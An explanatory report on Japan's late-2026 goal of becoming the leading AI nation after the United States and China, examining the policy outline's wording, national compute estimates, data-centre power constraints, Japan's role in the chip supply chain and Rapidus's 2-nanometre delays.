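# Japan's standing in AI compared with the United States and China, November 2026

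## What Japan declared in November 2026

On November 25, 2026, the Japanese government showed the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) an outline that sets a new national goal of becoming a leading country in artificial intelligence (AI) after the United States and China. The outline covers the economic security sections of three national security documents that the government is revising. In Japanese official usage, economic security means protecting the country's safety and prosperity through economic measures. The party broadly approved the outline, according to the news agency Jiji Press in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

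Besides the rank, the government wants Japan to rely less on other countries for its AI, because it expects diplomacy and defence to depend on economic and technological strength. It plans to invest heavily in automated driving and in physical AI, meaning AI that acts through robots, vehicles or other machines, and it wants a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries. The newspaper Sankei had reported on the draft before the party meeting, and *借鑒烏克蘭 日本安保三文書修訂將強調基礎建設「韌性」*, by the Taiwanese journalist 洪 (2026), relayed two further points from that report. The National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet's security staff, would direct the use of AI across all government departments that deal with security, and the government would do more to protect sensitive data and data centres.

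The economy ministry's *経済安全保障に関する産業・技術基盤強化の検討状況と今後の方向性* (2025) distinguishes two of these aims, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability, using definitions that an LDP policy group wrote in 2020. Strategic autonomy means strengthening the foundations of daily life and the economy and avoiding excessive dependence on other countries. Strategic indispensability means enlarging the fields in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. Suppose a Japanese company makes warehouse robots that follow spoken orders. If the AI that interprets the orders runs on an American firm's servers, the company lacks autonomy, because the robots stop when that firm or its government withdraws the service. If warehouses in Germany and Texas can find no other robot that grips as well, they depend on the company, and Japan has some bargaining power. The same company can be in both positions at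 once, and neither is the same as Japan ranking third in AI.

### "After", "next after" or "third"

News reports for foreign readers worded the goal differently. Jiji wrote of a leading nation "after" the United States and China. Koha Jonë's *Japonia synon fuqinë e tretë në inteligjencën artificiale* (2026), an Albanian report based on Kyodo, another Japanese news agency, says Japan aims to be the world's third AI power. In South Korea, the headline of *日, 안보 3대 문서에 'AI 주권' 명시...美中 이어 세계 3위 목표* (오, 2026) gives the goal as third place, while the text gives it as "around third".

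The Japanese phrase is 米中に次ぐ立ち位置 (*beichū ni tsugu tachiichi*), "a standing next after the United States and China". It appears in *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (2026), slides that the National Security Secretariat (内閣官房国家安全保障局) presented to a government panel of experts on August 4. In the full sentence, Japan plays a major role in building a trustworthy AI ecosystem centred on the Indo-Pacific, and establishes that standing in AI. The November outline seems to keep most of this. *日本政府称要在AI领域确立“仅次于美国和中国的地位”* (2026), a Global Times brief of November 26 carried by the Chinese finance site Sina Finance (新浪财经), quotes a position "second only to the United States and China" and also mentions a leading role in the Indo-Pacific.

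The phrase implies third place but contains no ordinal. The verb *tsugu* means to come next in order, and a country that comes next after two others is third. "Third" is therefore a fair translation, while the English "after" is weaker than the original, since a country in sixth place also comes after the leaders. Officials could have written 世界第3位, "third in the world", but they chose *tachiichi*, a looser word for where somebody stands in relation to others. This report calls the aim the "third-place goal", although nobody has specified which ranking it refers to.

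The third-place goal also has no deadline. Jiji reported no year, budget or measure for it, and the Secretariat gave none in August. By contrast, in the 2022 version of the documents the government committed to bringing defence spending to 2 percent of GDP by fiscal 2027, which can be checked against the budget tables. Checking the third-place goal first requires deciding whether to count computing power, chips, models, money, researchers or use, and Japan may rank differently on each.

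### Status of the draft

The revised documents were still drafts on December 4, and the Cabinet had not adopted them. That day, *日本下周就修订安保三文件汇总意见* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, relayed Japanese reports that the government hoped to finish the revision on December 18. The panel of experts was due to submit its report the week before that.

The open disputes were over nuclear policy and defence spending. On December 1 an LDP security commission was debating nuclear-powered submarines and possible exceptions to the three non-nuclear principles, Japan's policy of not possessing or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country. The same day the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, agreed that the government's proposal of close to 60 trillion yen for defence over five years was not enough. 中国新闻网's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026), which collects these reports from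 the Japanese press, mentions no dispute over AI. The LDP has already given its broad approval, so the AI goal will probably reach the final text, though its wording could still change.

### Why a security strategy has an AI goal

*【1分解説】安保三文書とは* (石附, 2025), written for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, explains the hierarchy of Japan's three security documents. The National Security Strategy is the highest policy document on security and covers diplomacy, economic security, technology and cyberspace as well as defence. The National Defense Strategy comes under it and sets out how Japan should prepare and use its forces. The Defense Buildup Program comes next and sets what to buy, when, and at what cost.

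The Cabinet adopted the current three security documents on December 16, 2022. The strategy was meant to cover about ten years, and the buildup program covers fiscal 2023 to 2027 at about 43 trillion yen, so the government is rewriting both early, as the news site 日本時事新聞's *自民、安保三文書の改定へ党内議論を開始 防衛省は無人機や太平洋側の守りなど5事項を検討* (2026) points out. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the revision in a policy speech in October 2025, and the LDP opened talks on November 20 that year. Itsunori Onodera, a former defence minister who chaired the party's security commission, told colleagues that Japan's surroundings had changed greatly since 2022, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Begins Talks to Update Key National Security Documents* (2025).

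The 2022 strategy already counted economic and technological strength among five elements of national power, alongside diplomacy, defence and information. The Secretariat expanded this list in April 2026. 内閣官房国家安全保障局's *我が国を取り巻く安全保障環境の変化と「総合的な国力」の重要性* (2026) adds skilled people as a sixth element and describes an age in which economic and technological power determine diplomatic and defensive power, citing AI's rapid progress among the reasons. When the government briefed the LDP on the documents as a whole on November 11, it listed innovation in AI and similar technologies as one of six "transformations" in Japan's security environment, according to しんぶん赤旗's *安保３文書 概要判明* (2026), a report in the Communist Party's newspaper.

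Japan's interest in AI is partly military, as the defence ministry wants to use it to process data faster and follow the course of a battle. But the third-place goal appears in the economic security sections, where the argument is about supply. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's military users. In February it put twenty Japanese companies and institutions on a list that bars them from receiving such goods and another twenty on a list for stricter checks. In June it did the same to forty more. The Secretariat set out these dates in its August slides and concluded that Japan should watch for similar weaknesses in other goods.

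AI is an obvious candidate, though its main supplier is the United States rather than China. American services dominate among ordinary users of AI, according to the Secretariat. Because the United States is Japan's ally, a deliberate cut-off is presumably much less likely than with Chinese minerals, but it could do more damage in some respects. A robot maker that cannot get rare-earth magnets has to stop building new robots, but if it loses its AI service, it may also have to switch off the robots it has already sold.

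### From the AI Act to the outline

The other source of the goal is Japan's civilian AI policy, which is recent. Parliament enacted the AI Act, a law to promote AI research and use, in May 2025. Under that law, the government drew up the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 to guide its AI policy across all ministries.

About half a year into the plan, by June 2026, the government had published a draft revision because the technology had moved so fast. The draft drew attention to cyberattacks that exploit AI, with advanced models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in mind. It proposed closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which draws on Jiji. This is in slight tension with the later call for less reliance on other countries, although a government can want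 both.

Japanese policy documents took up the language of sovereignty at about the same time. In May 2026 an LDP subcommittee published a policy paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, that lists three changes of outlook for the country, the first being a move from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". The Cabinet adopted the Second AI Basic Plan on July 14. The plan uses "AI Sovereignty" to mean AI autonomy, the ability to choose, run and replace AI systems without depending on any one country or company. Three weeks later the Secretariat put autonomy and the rank side by side in its slides for the security strategy.

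On the civilian side, the government's expert panel on AI strategy met on October 26 to discuss what AI should do for administration, industry and daily life by 2030. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) also reports plans for working groups on amending the AI Act and devising indicators. So the government was still deciding how to measure progress in AI while it was drafting a goal of third place.

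### What an AI system consists of

The robot maker from the earlier example needs a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. The model turns an input (a spoken order and a camera image) into an output (a movement of the arm). Training and running the model both use compute, which is the processing capacity for AI systems. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the outputs are good. For a large model, this occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and the developer does it again for each new version. Running the model means using the finished parameters, which happens every time someone gives a robot an order. Each run takes little compute, but a busy warehouse needs a great many runs.

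Few companies train a large model from scratch. The robot maker would more likely start with a foundation model, which a developer has trained on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks, and train it a little further on recordings of its own robots at work. It would first have to choose which foundation model to use.

The robot maker could use a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Developers of these models usually keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, so the company would send out its orders and images and receive answers back. It would get the best performance available, but the developer could change the terms. Alternatively, the company could download an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone, and run it on its own premises. Nobody could switch off that copy remotely, but the company would need its own processors and would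 still depend on the original developer for the next version. Downloading a model also doesn't make it Japanese. According to the National Security Secretariat, American and Chinese models are about level among the open models that software developers use, and far ahead of those from other countries.

The model is only one layer of the AI stack, a set of technologies in which each depends on others beneath it.

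| Layer | What it is | For the robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and data centres | Power, cooling and buildings full of linked servers | The place where the model trains and perhaps also runs |
| Chips | Processors that do the calculations and memory that feeds them | Servers for training, smaller processors inside each robot |
| Data | Text, images and recordings for training | Years of logged arm movements |
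| Models | Trained parameters | A foundation model, adapted to gripping and shelving |
| Applications | The product that a customer buys | A robot that shelves boxes on a spoken order |

The Secretariat's plan for Japan somewhat resembles that of a company that excels at the bottom layer of this table, where the product is, and buys in nearly everything above it. In its August slides, the Secretariat describes the United States and China as pursuing autonomy and superiority at every layer, while Japan concentrates on applications, physical AI and vertical AI, which is built for one industry or kind of work with that field's own data. The Secretariat reasons that Japanese industry has unusually good data. The government is therefore helping developers collect data from working robots and obtain compute, and it wants to build up the other layers with friendly countries.

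That seems a sensible use of limited resources, but it makes the third-place goal harder to interpret. Japan starts with some strength if the ranking is about robots, but if it covers the whole stack, that strength has to make up for whatever is missing in the layers robots depend on. The Secretariat itself warned about those layers, saying that data centres, electricity and compute could become the bottleneck as demand for AI grows.

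## Computing power: data centres, processors and electricity

The Secretariat's warning about compute is hard to check because chip companies seldom disclose exactly how many AI processors they sell. Researchers have to estimate the numbers, and most public estimates, such as *AI Chip Sales*, come from one group, Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI. These estimates are fairly detailed for the United States and China but include little on Japan, so comparing Japan with them requires adding up its individual machines.

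### How researchers count a country's compute

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak rates come from specification sheets, and real workloads run slower.

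Epoch uses company revenue, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips have been sold, usually to within a factor of about 1.5. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used these data to put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was probably too low, because the total rose by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, presumably because the fourth-quarter data were incomplete. A later Epoch analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the number sold through 2025 at 20.2 million.

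Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold increase in the total in a year as of November 2026, which would bring it to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At that rate, a country has to multiply its own compute by 2.6 every year to keep its share.

Sales figures do not show where chips end up, since a server maker in one country may buy them and ship the finished servers to another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* therefore also uses customs records. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which is consistent with smuggling.

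Another way to measure computing power is to look for the data centres themselves, which researchers at Epoch AI do using news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and permits, then calculate how many chips that power could run. This gives good information about the sites they find, but in March 2026 those sites held only about 26 percent of the world's AI compute. The researchers look for the biggest sites first, so the method probably undercounts a country whose processors are spread across many small buildings. It also undercounts a secretive country, which is why the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds.

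The third approach measures electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. The chips account for 11.8 GW, which Stanford HAI multiplied by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and the rest of the building. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is a factor of about two, which would give under 24 GW for the same chips. Actual consumption is lower than capacity, averaging 60 to 80 percent of it at the large sites Epoch AI follows.

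Power is a particularly poor guide to computing capacity when countries use different chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 946 MW, so it gets about two and a half times as much computing capacity from each megawatt.

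### Location, ownership and access

Microsoft, an American company, can own a server in Osaka and rent it to a company in Singapore, so the countries where a server is located, owned and used may all differ. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch's paper on large AI machines, a system's location doesn't determine who uses it because so many systems are available through the cloud.

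Chip ownership is also an imperfect measure of a country's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of frontier models run them on chips they don't own. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States.

China's share of world compute ranges from about 5 to 14 percent, depending on what is counted. Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Measured in gigawatts, the share in the same database is about 11 percent, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* notes, presumably because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled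 chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million.

| What is counted | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | "Marginal" |
| AI compute by final destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% |
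| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Part of the remainder |
| AI compute that developers can use, including rented and smuggled chips | No comparable figure | About 14% | No comparable figure |
| Data centres of every size and purpose, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 222 |

The last row is the easiest to find but the least useful for AI, because it counts a bank's small server room the same as Colossus 2. It ranks Germany and the United Kingdom ahead of China, and Japan tenth. Stanford HAI cautions that these counts ignore size, capacity and use.

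Epoch AI called Japan, Germany and France "marginal" in its May 2025 summary of known clusters, although all three had been strong in traditional supercomputing. An earlier Epoch estimate, relayed in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, put the European Union third, followed by Norway and then Japan. That would make Japan fifth, or possibly lower if the EU's members were ranked separately. The estimate is old and second-hand, and Norway's and Japan's totals may have been small enough for one new data centre to reverse their order. Even so, it does not support the idea that Japan already ranks third, behind the United States and China.

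### Japan's machines

Japan's largest public machine for AI is ABCI 3.0. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body, owns it and has let companies and universities train foundation models on it since January 2025. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around Nvidia processors, and its theoretical peak is about 6.2 exaflops, or 6.2 × 10^18 operations a second, at 16-bit precision. These details come from Atsushi Sumikawa's account in Asia Times. An Nvidia H100 processor performs roughly 10^15 such operations a second, so ABCI 3.0 is equivalent to about 6,200 H100s.

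Introl's *Japan's $135B AI Revolution*, from a firm that sells data-centre services, describes a system at SoftBank, the telecommunications company, with more than 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia makes for AI). It gives the system's computing power as 13.7 exaflops, eventually rising to 25.7. If SoftBank's figures are for 16-bit precision, that is about 13,700 H100-equivalents, rising to 25,700. AIST also has a machine for quantum-computing research, ABCI-Q, with 2,000 H100s.

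Together the three machines come to about 22,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1 percent of the chips sold worldwide through 2025. Japan's true total must be well above this, since the figure omits American cloud providers and every smaller Japanese provider.

| Machine or site | Owner | Size | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | 6.2 exaflops | Nvidia H200 | Running since January 2025 |
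| SoftBank's GPU cluster | SoftBank | 13.7 exaflops, then 25.7 | Nvidia, including B200 | Running, with expansion planned |
| Successor to Fugaku | Japanese state | Not settled in the AI plan | Not settled in the AI plan | In development |
| Tomakomai, Hokkaido | SoftBank and IDC Frontier | Over 300 MW, first phase 50 MW | Not announced in megawatt plans | Under construction |
| Sakai, Osaka | SoftBank | 150 MW, expandable to 400 MW | Not announced in megawatt plans | Conversion of a Sharp factory |
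| Tsukuba, Ibaraki | Goodman Group (Australia) | Up to 1,000 MW | Depends on tenants | Under construction |

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the government to developing a successor to Fugaku, Japan's flagship scientific supercomputer, as part of a research computing network "suited to the AI era", and to expanding the compute that researchers share. The new machine would also have to serve climate scientists and chemists, so only part of its capacity would be available for training AI.

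Companies can rent GPUs from Japanese providers such as Sakura Internet, KDDI and GMO. The economy ministry has given all three, and SoftBank, funding to expand. Sakura charges more than the global marketplaces, but its servers are in Japan and on the government's register of approved cloud services, according to Spheron, a competing seller. SoftBank announced its own GPU cloud in May 2026, with a commercial launch planned for that October. Spheron calls it the first credible domestic service to run Nvidia's current Blackwell chips at scale, which is a fairly strong endorsement from a competitor and suggests that Japan had little such capacity before.

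Sumikawa reports that domestic providers supplied 30 percent of Japan's GPU cloud services, a share that the ministry wants to raise. The figure is only a rough sign that foreign companies supplied most of the market. It seems to date from 2025, before SoftBank's launch, and it is unclear whether it refers to processors, spending or demand. The article's numbers also need some caution, because it puts the ministry's cloud programme at "more than 100 million yen ($6.8 million)", although 100 million yen is worth less than a million dollars.

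The American companies are expanding too. Introl's *Japan's $28 Billion AI Data Center Boom Collides with 10-Year Power Wait* reports that Amazon has opened three cloud zones in Japan for AI, Oracle is spending $8 billion on two regions with H100 and H200 chips, and Microsoft has committed $2.9 billion. These sites would raise Japan's rank when computing power is counted by location, but not when it is counted by owner. They are still useful to a Japanese robot maker, which can rent the nearby machines today, but being able to rent them does not mean Japan could control them in a crisis.

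Many of the buildings also have foreign owners. Baxtel's *Japan Data Center Market*, an industry directory, lists AirTrunk as the largest provider, with 245 MW in operation at six sites. MC Digital Realty has 195 MW, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT 124 MW and SoftBank 95 MW. AirTrunk belongs to the American investment firm Blackstone, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan*.

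The four providers' total is about 660 MW, and much of that must go to ordinary business computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that a single American AI site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW in November 2026.

### What Japan's largest cluster could train

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the rate of each chip, times the fraction of that rate the chips achieve in practice, times the duration in seconds. The fraction is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other; 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. For 10,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days:

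10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The rate given is for 16-bit arithmetic. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the rate on each machine below, so their relative speeds would stay about the same.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,200 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| SoftBank's cluster | 13,700 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| SoftBank's cluster after expansion | 25,700 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
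| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | 3.6 × 10^27 |

American developers have stopped reporting how much compute they use for training, so any comparison with their actual models is approximate. Stanford HAI puts the power draw for training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, at more than 100 MW. The index's totals of 29.6 GW and 17.1 million H100-equivalents work out to about 1.7 kW per H100-equivalent, so 100 MW would power nearly 60,000. Over 90 days, those chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. SoftBank's present cluster would need a little over a year to do the same, which is slow but conceivable.

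Grok 3 is nearly two years old, though, and Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SoftBank's cluster would have to run for about 21 years to match 90 days of Colossus 2. Developers don't necessarily devote a whole site to one training run, and they need much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers, but Japanese developers have those needs too.

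None of this stops a Japanese company from training a large model abroad. It could rent 100,000 processors in Texas if it had enough money and that many were available. Japan's position in a ranking by access to processors would therefore depend heavily on what its developers can afford, while ranking countries by where the processors are located reflects what Japan can build and supply with power.

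SoftBank's Tomakomai data centre, under construction in November 2026, would considerably increase Japan's computing power. If SoftBank filled the 50 MW first phase with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that phase would hold around 60,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the company's present cluster. At the same efficiency, the full 300 MW would hold about 370,000, less than a third of what Colossus 2 already had.

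### Electricity and where to build

Introl gives a headline figure of ten years for the wait to connect a data centre to the grid, with the worst delays around Tokyo. The company sells services to developers facing these delays, and ten years is probably closer to the longest wait than to the usual one. Even a five-year wait would be a serious handicap, because a developer who applied in 2026 would not get power until 2031, several generations of chips later.

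The cause is partly a shortage of transmission capacity. A large data centre draws as much power as a city, nearly all the time and at one point on the network, so the grid company may need to build substations and high-voltage lines before it can connect one. Building a power station elsewhere does not remove that need. Data centres also cluster in places such as Inzai, east of Tokyo, which AirTrunk and NTT have both chosen and where each new site competes for the same local capacity. NTT has responded at nearby Shiroi by forming a joint venture with the grid company, TEPCO Power Grid. The campus is planned to have 50 MW, of which the first 24 MW should be ready in April 2027.

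The price of electricity would rarely decide whether a country can have a large cluster. Power is expensive in Japan because the country imports most of its fuel. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 1.7 kilowatts each would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. If electricity cost 10 yen more per kilowatt-hour than at a rival site abroad, the cluster would cost an extra 1.5 billion yen a year to run, or roughly $10 million. Horinger cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 10,000 would cost $790 million at the same rate. Nvidia chips are likely to be cheaper for the same computing, but even at half that cost, the extra spending on electricity would be only 2 or 3 percent of the initial investment each year. It matters more to companies that run models for customers on thin margins.

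Nuclear power could help with supply. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has restarted only some of them. A large reactor produces about 1 GW, enough for one site on the scale of New Carlisle, and it runs day and night, as a data centre does. But most of the restarted reactors are in western Japan, where the grid runs at 60 hertz. Tokyo's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the converter stations between the two can carry only a limited amount of power. A restart in the west therefore helps a data centre in Osaka or Kyushu more than one in Inzai.

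This is a good reason to put data centres where the power is, and the government is trying to do so. In "Watt-Bit Collaboration", which began under the previous prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, data-centre operators and power companies plan their networks together. The Second AI Basic Plan continues this and steers new centres towards "GX Strategic Areas" (GX is the government's term for the shift to a low-carbon economy). Centres built after 2029 must also meet an energy-efficiency standard or pay a penalty, according to Introl's *Japan AI Infrastructure*.

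AI models can be trained far from their users, because nobody is waiting for an answer during training and optical fibre carries data from Hokkaido to Tokyo in a fraction of a second. Tomakomai in Hokkaido, where SoftBank stresses renewable power, suits this work. A robot that has to react to a falling box within milliseconds needs its computing on board or in a small centre close to the factory. Japan's plans for physical AI will therefore need some capacity in the crowded industrial regions, no matter how much training moves north.

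## Chips: what Japan supplies and what it must buy

Japan's largest AI clusters run on processors that Nvidia designs in California and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes mostly at home. TSMC could not make them without Japanese wafers, chemicals and machines. This mutual dependence is not equal at every step of manufacture.

### From silicon to a server

Nvidia's engineers design an AI accelerator such as the H100 with specialised software, most of it American, and send the finished layout to TSMC.

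A chip starts as very pure silicon. A manufacturer melts the silicon, draws it into a single crystal, slices the crystal into discs called wafers, 300 millimetres across, and polishes them. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

TSMC then builds the circuit in dozens of layers. For a typical layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a scanner projects a pattern onto it through a mask. After developing the resist, TSMC etches the exposed areas, deposits new material and cleans the wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes scanners that use it. Nikon and Canon led lithography until the 1990s but never brought an EUV scanner to market. Japanese companies still supply much of what a chipmaker uses alongside ASML's scanner, including the resist,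 the machine that applies it, the blank masks and the equipment that inspects them.

A wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as the H100. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it, so its Hiroshima plant is now American-owned.

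TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package, on a substrate that carries signals to the circuit board. The insulating film in the substrate comes from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. After a final test, manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers.

The shares below are rounded industry estimates from about 2023 to 2025. Companies and research firms define these markets differently, so the figures are only precise enough to distinguish a near-monopoly from a strong position.

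| Step | Leading suppliers | Japan's approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | Very small |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | Half |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | 90% |
| Blank masks for EUV | Hoya, AGC | Nearly all |
| Inspection of masks with EUV light | Lasertec | Nearly all |
| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | 90% |
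| EUV scanners | ASML | None |
| Wafer-cleaning machines | Screen, Tokyo Electron | Over half |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | None in commercial production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No Japanese-owned maker |
| Grinding and cutting machines | Disco | 70 to 80% |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto | Over 90% |
| Package substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron (Taiwan) | Large |
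| Chip testers | Advantest, Teradyne (US) | Over half |

Japan's economy ministry has estimated that the country supplies about half of the chip industry's materials and about 30 percent of its equipment. Japan has more near-monopolies in the supply chain than any other country, but most are in small markets. A blank wafer costs on the order of $100. If 40 of the 60 H100s on it work and Nvidia sells them for $25,000 each, the wafer brings in $1 million. Most of that money goes to the companies that design the processor, fabricate it and make its memory, and Japan has no major company in any of those three businesses.

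### American and Chinese chips

The United States is strongest in AI chip design, where Japan is weakest. Besides Nvidia and its rivals, it has the main suppliers of design software and three of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Its main weakness is that TSMC makes most of its AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC began producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Japan is just as exposed to disruption in Taiwan, and it does not have American chip designs or Intel's factories to fall back on.

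China has had to build more of the chip supply chain itself. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, makes them. Because SMIC cannot buy EUV scanners, it uses older machines and exposes each fine layer several times, which adds steps and causes more defects. The United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next accelerators would use its own memory. These limits help explain why Huawei's site at Horinger gets so little computing from each megawatt.

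China can therefore make an AI accelerator largely at home, though it is an inferior one and made partly with imported tools. Japanese companies supply many of the world's best chipmaking materials and machines, but Japan cannot yet make a competitive accelerator. This puts Japan further behind China in chips than readers might infer from the table of suppliers.

### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, with government support, to bring leading-edge fabrication back to Japan. Its factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, is meant to make 2-nanometre chips. "2-nanometre" is a trade name for a generation of technology and doesn't match any one measurement on the chip. This generation's distinguishing feature is the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, reducing leakage.

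Rapidus based its process on a design that IBM announced in 2021, and sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). The company plans to process wafers one at a time throughout the early stages of manufacture, while competitors often process them in batches. This would give it data on each wafer, which should help it find faults and deliver small orders sooner.

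Rapidus received an EUV scanner from ASML in December 2024, started its pilot line in April 2025, and by July had made transistors with the expected electrical properties. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips the first wafers had produced (Bloomberg Government, *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype*, 2025). A year later, Rapidus had still not published its yield, the proportion of chips that work.

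#### The memory cells

In November 2026, people familiar with the project said that Rapidus could not yet make usable static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor. *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese financial site's report of their account, adds that Rapidus had needed stable SRAM by the summer to begin production on time and was at least months behind. Dust and particles in the cleanroom had also been a problem. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) says that the transistors work but that the memory cells are considerably harder to make.

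The reason is mostly arithmetic. An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors that have to match closely, and an H100 has about 400 million such cells in its largest cache alone. If each cell fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* cells work is:

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−*pN*)

If one cell in a billion failed, 67 percent of the caches would be perfect, but if one in ten million failed, practically none would be. Designers include spare cells to replace faulty ones, so real chips tolerate more failures than this. Even so, a few good transistors on a test wafer are very weak evidence that a large chip will work.

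Rapidus answered that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. It declined to discuss technical details, which a spokesperson called confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). But it pointed to a panel of outside experts, appointed by a government agency, that had reported progress in September. Rapidus chairman Tetsuro Higashi had said in October that the project was on schedule.

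#### The December delay

About three weeks later, Rapidus postponed mass production of its high-performance chips to fiscal 2028 or later but kept the earlier date for a general version. According to *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026), the Emirati newspaper البيان's version of a Reuters report, the company said that rapid progress in AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications, so it would introduce products in stages rather than wait until one design kit met every requirement.

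A process design kit contains the rules and data that a chip designer needs to use a factory. Rapidus had planned to provide two kits during fiscal 2026, one for cars and robots and one for AI data centres, but the data-centre kit now needs major changes, according to a Nikkei article summarised by the Global Times. Nikkei also reported that work to improve the memory cells was well behind, and expected yields to take time to rise even after production begins.

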